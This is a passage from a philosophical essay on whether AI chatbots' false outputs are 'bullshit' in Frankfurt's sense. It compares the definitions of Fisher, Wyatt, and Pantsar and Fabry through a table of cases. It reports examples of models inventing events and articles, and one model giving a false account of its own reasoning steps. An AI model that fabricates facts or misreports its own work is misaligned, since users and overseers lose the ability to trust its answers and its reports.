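Belonging to a species that cares about things doesn't make anyone truthful. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who visits a town and says that its people are what make it wonderful. He doesn't know whether this is true, and the town may owe everything to its natural resources. He also doesn't mind whether the audience believes it, as long as they think he is sincere. He is bullshitting by Frankfurt's own standard, even though he has votes and a reputation to lose.

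The constitutive reading must therefore require a speaker to care about truth in particular, and to care about it on the subject in question, because the same politician may be careful about the truth when the subject is his children's medicine. On this version, we can't call people truthful and models untruthful as groups, since many things people say would also fail the requirement.

David, the patient who went to check on his dead mother, is a harder case. By going to look, he showed much of what Williams called accuracy, as well as sincerity. A defender can accept that David was truthful, but must then accept that a truthful man would have badly misled anyone who relied on him for facts about his family.

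If a speaker can be truthful and still be as wrong as David was, critics of AI can't use a model's lack of truthfulness to judge whether it gave a patient the right dose. The definition matters more after something has gone wrong. A patient can reproach a doctor who didn't bother to look at the scan, and expect her to feel that she owes him better. Reproaching a model might change its next answer, but if Haugeland is right, the model can't owe anyone anything, and the complaint should go to the people who built it or chose to use it.

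Haugeland's view also undermines the charge that models are bullshitters. Nobody calls a stone blind, because a stone could never have had sight. If only a responsible being can be at fault over truth, a model without responsibility is neither truthful nor untruthful. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, the Glasgow philosophers argue instead that chatbots are bullshit machines because they "cannot care." This follows if indifference is just the absence of concern, but then calling a model indifferent is not a criticism, as it is when we say it of the student. Times Higher Education's opinion piece *ChatGPT is not bullshit* also objects that the charge misunderstands Frankfurt, whose project was moral.

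### Whether the words fit language models

Fisher thinks a deeper problem with the charge is that a model without intentions may not say anything at all. Wind in the trees can make a sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet. But a model's outputs differ from the wind's because they answer people's questions, as developers designed them to. Fisher therefore looks for something like indifference that doesn't require a mind, and calls it "mindless bullshitting", which means giving factual content in reply to a factual question without first assessing whether that content is true.

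In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, a former British prime minister, fell into a pond. Fisher knew of no such event, but ChatGPT described one in the summer of 1992, with photographers present and Major soaked but good-humoured. A month later, it answered the same question by saying there was no record of the event. Although the system seemed to have begun checking its answers, Fisher adds that other users could still get invented stories.

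Developers can build in checks that compare a model's draft answer with reference texts before the user sees it, retrieve the answer from a document, or pass a calculation to other software. Fisher argues that a model that uses such checks is no longer bullshitting, even if its source is wrong, just as a person who repeats a false belief in good faith isn't a bullshitter. On this account, how prone any speaker is to bullshit, human or model, depends on the speaker's own make-up.

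This is close to the parity objection, because it lets us ask the same question about both kinds of speaker. But Fisher requires only that the model take some account of truth, so even a very poor check would be enough. If the definition also covers people, which Fisher leaves open, it has the strange result that HW was bullshitting when he confabulated an honest but unchecked answer about his marriage.

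David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan (2025) would rather drop Frankfurt's definition and judge the output. Wyatt summarizes their three reasons in *Output first*, a set of slides for a talk. First, models that developers have tuned for correctness appear to track truth, so calling them wholly indifferent is misleading. Second, human bullshitters can care about truth, but whether models can is highly contentious. Third, on the Glasgow philosophers' account, everything a model writes is bullshit, including its good answers. Wyatt imagines asking ChatGPT for five recent articles on a theory of truth and getting five that don't exist, then asking Claude to review a draft and getting a report of real flaws. Most people would call only the list of articles bullshit.

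Wyatt doesn't think these reasons are decisive, since a better account of the process might answer two of them. But he proposes his own definition, under which an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. The definition draws on the philosopher Florian Cova's work, which includes the story of a tourist in Nice who asks about a dish on the menu. The waiter calls it the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence, and the tourist gets sardines in oil. The name loosely describes the dish but doesn't help the tourist decide what to order.

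The table applies the three definitions to the same cases, supposing that Fisher's covers people as well.

| Case | Hicks, Humphries and Slater: no concern for truth | Fisher: no assessment of truth | Wyatt: no help to the inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man who doesn't know the way bluffs, and his directions happen to be right | Bullshit | Bullshit | Not bullshit |
| A patient who wants to be accurate gives a false memory without checking it | Not bullshit | Bullshit | Bullshit |
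| A model invents five articles | Bullshit | Bullshit | Bullshit |
| A model names the capital of France correctly without checking | Bullshit | Bullshit | Not bullshit |
| A model looks up an answer in a bad source and gets it wrong | Bullshit | Not bullshit | Bullshit |

Wyatt's definition is probably the most useful for someone deciding whether to use an answer, and it applies equally to people and models. But it no longer distinguishes the patient from a charlatan. Frankfurt wanted to describe something wrong with a speaker, which a definition based only on the words can't do. Because Wyatt's definition doesn't mention caring, it neither supports the constitutive reading nor counts against it.

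Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject the terms "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit". They treat all three as metaphors, which help only if the source of the metaphor is clear, resembles the thing we want to understand, and matches it part by part. "Hallucination" fails because hallucinating is a kind of conscious perception, while a chatbot produces language. "Bullshit" fails because a chatbot has no agenda to be honest or dishonest about. They think the Glasgow philosophers' suggestion that a chatbot's function is to deceive doesn't help, because it shifts attention from the chatbot to its designers' intentions, for which they see no evidence.

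Pantsar and Fabry object to the word "confabulation" because researchers can't agree on what it means, and because its clearest use is for false memories of one's own life, which a chatbot doesn't have. They add that people confabulate partly to make sense of themselves to others. In the abstract of a later version, published in the journal *Synthese*, they mention only hallucinating and bullshitting.

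The first of these points would count almost as much against using the word "confabulation" for people. Neurologists apply it to false memories, denied paralysis and the split-brain patient's explanation for choosing a shovel, which may have little in common. The point about memory is sound for invented citations but weaker for Claude's claim to have carried the 1. The nearest human parallel to that claim is someone giving a plausible but false reason for a choice, which need not involve remembering an event. Calling the claim confabulation is helpful if it leads people to distrust a model's account of its own steps, but misleading if they conclude that the model sincerely believes what it wrote.

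Pantsar and Fabry would prefer plain words such as "inaccurate" or "factually incorrect". These are safe and often enough, but they don't distinguish between a model that copies a wrong date from an encyclopedia and one that makes up a court case. A lawyer who wants to avoid a repeat needs to know which happened. The phrases "copied from a bad source" and "made up without a source" make this distinction, and people can use them without deciding whether the model cares.
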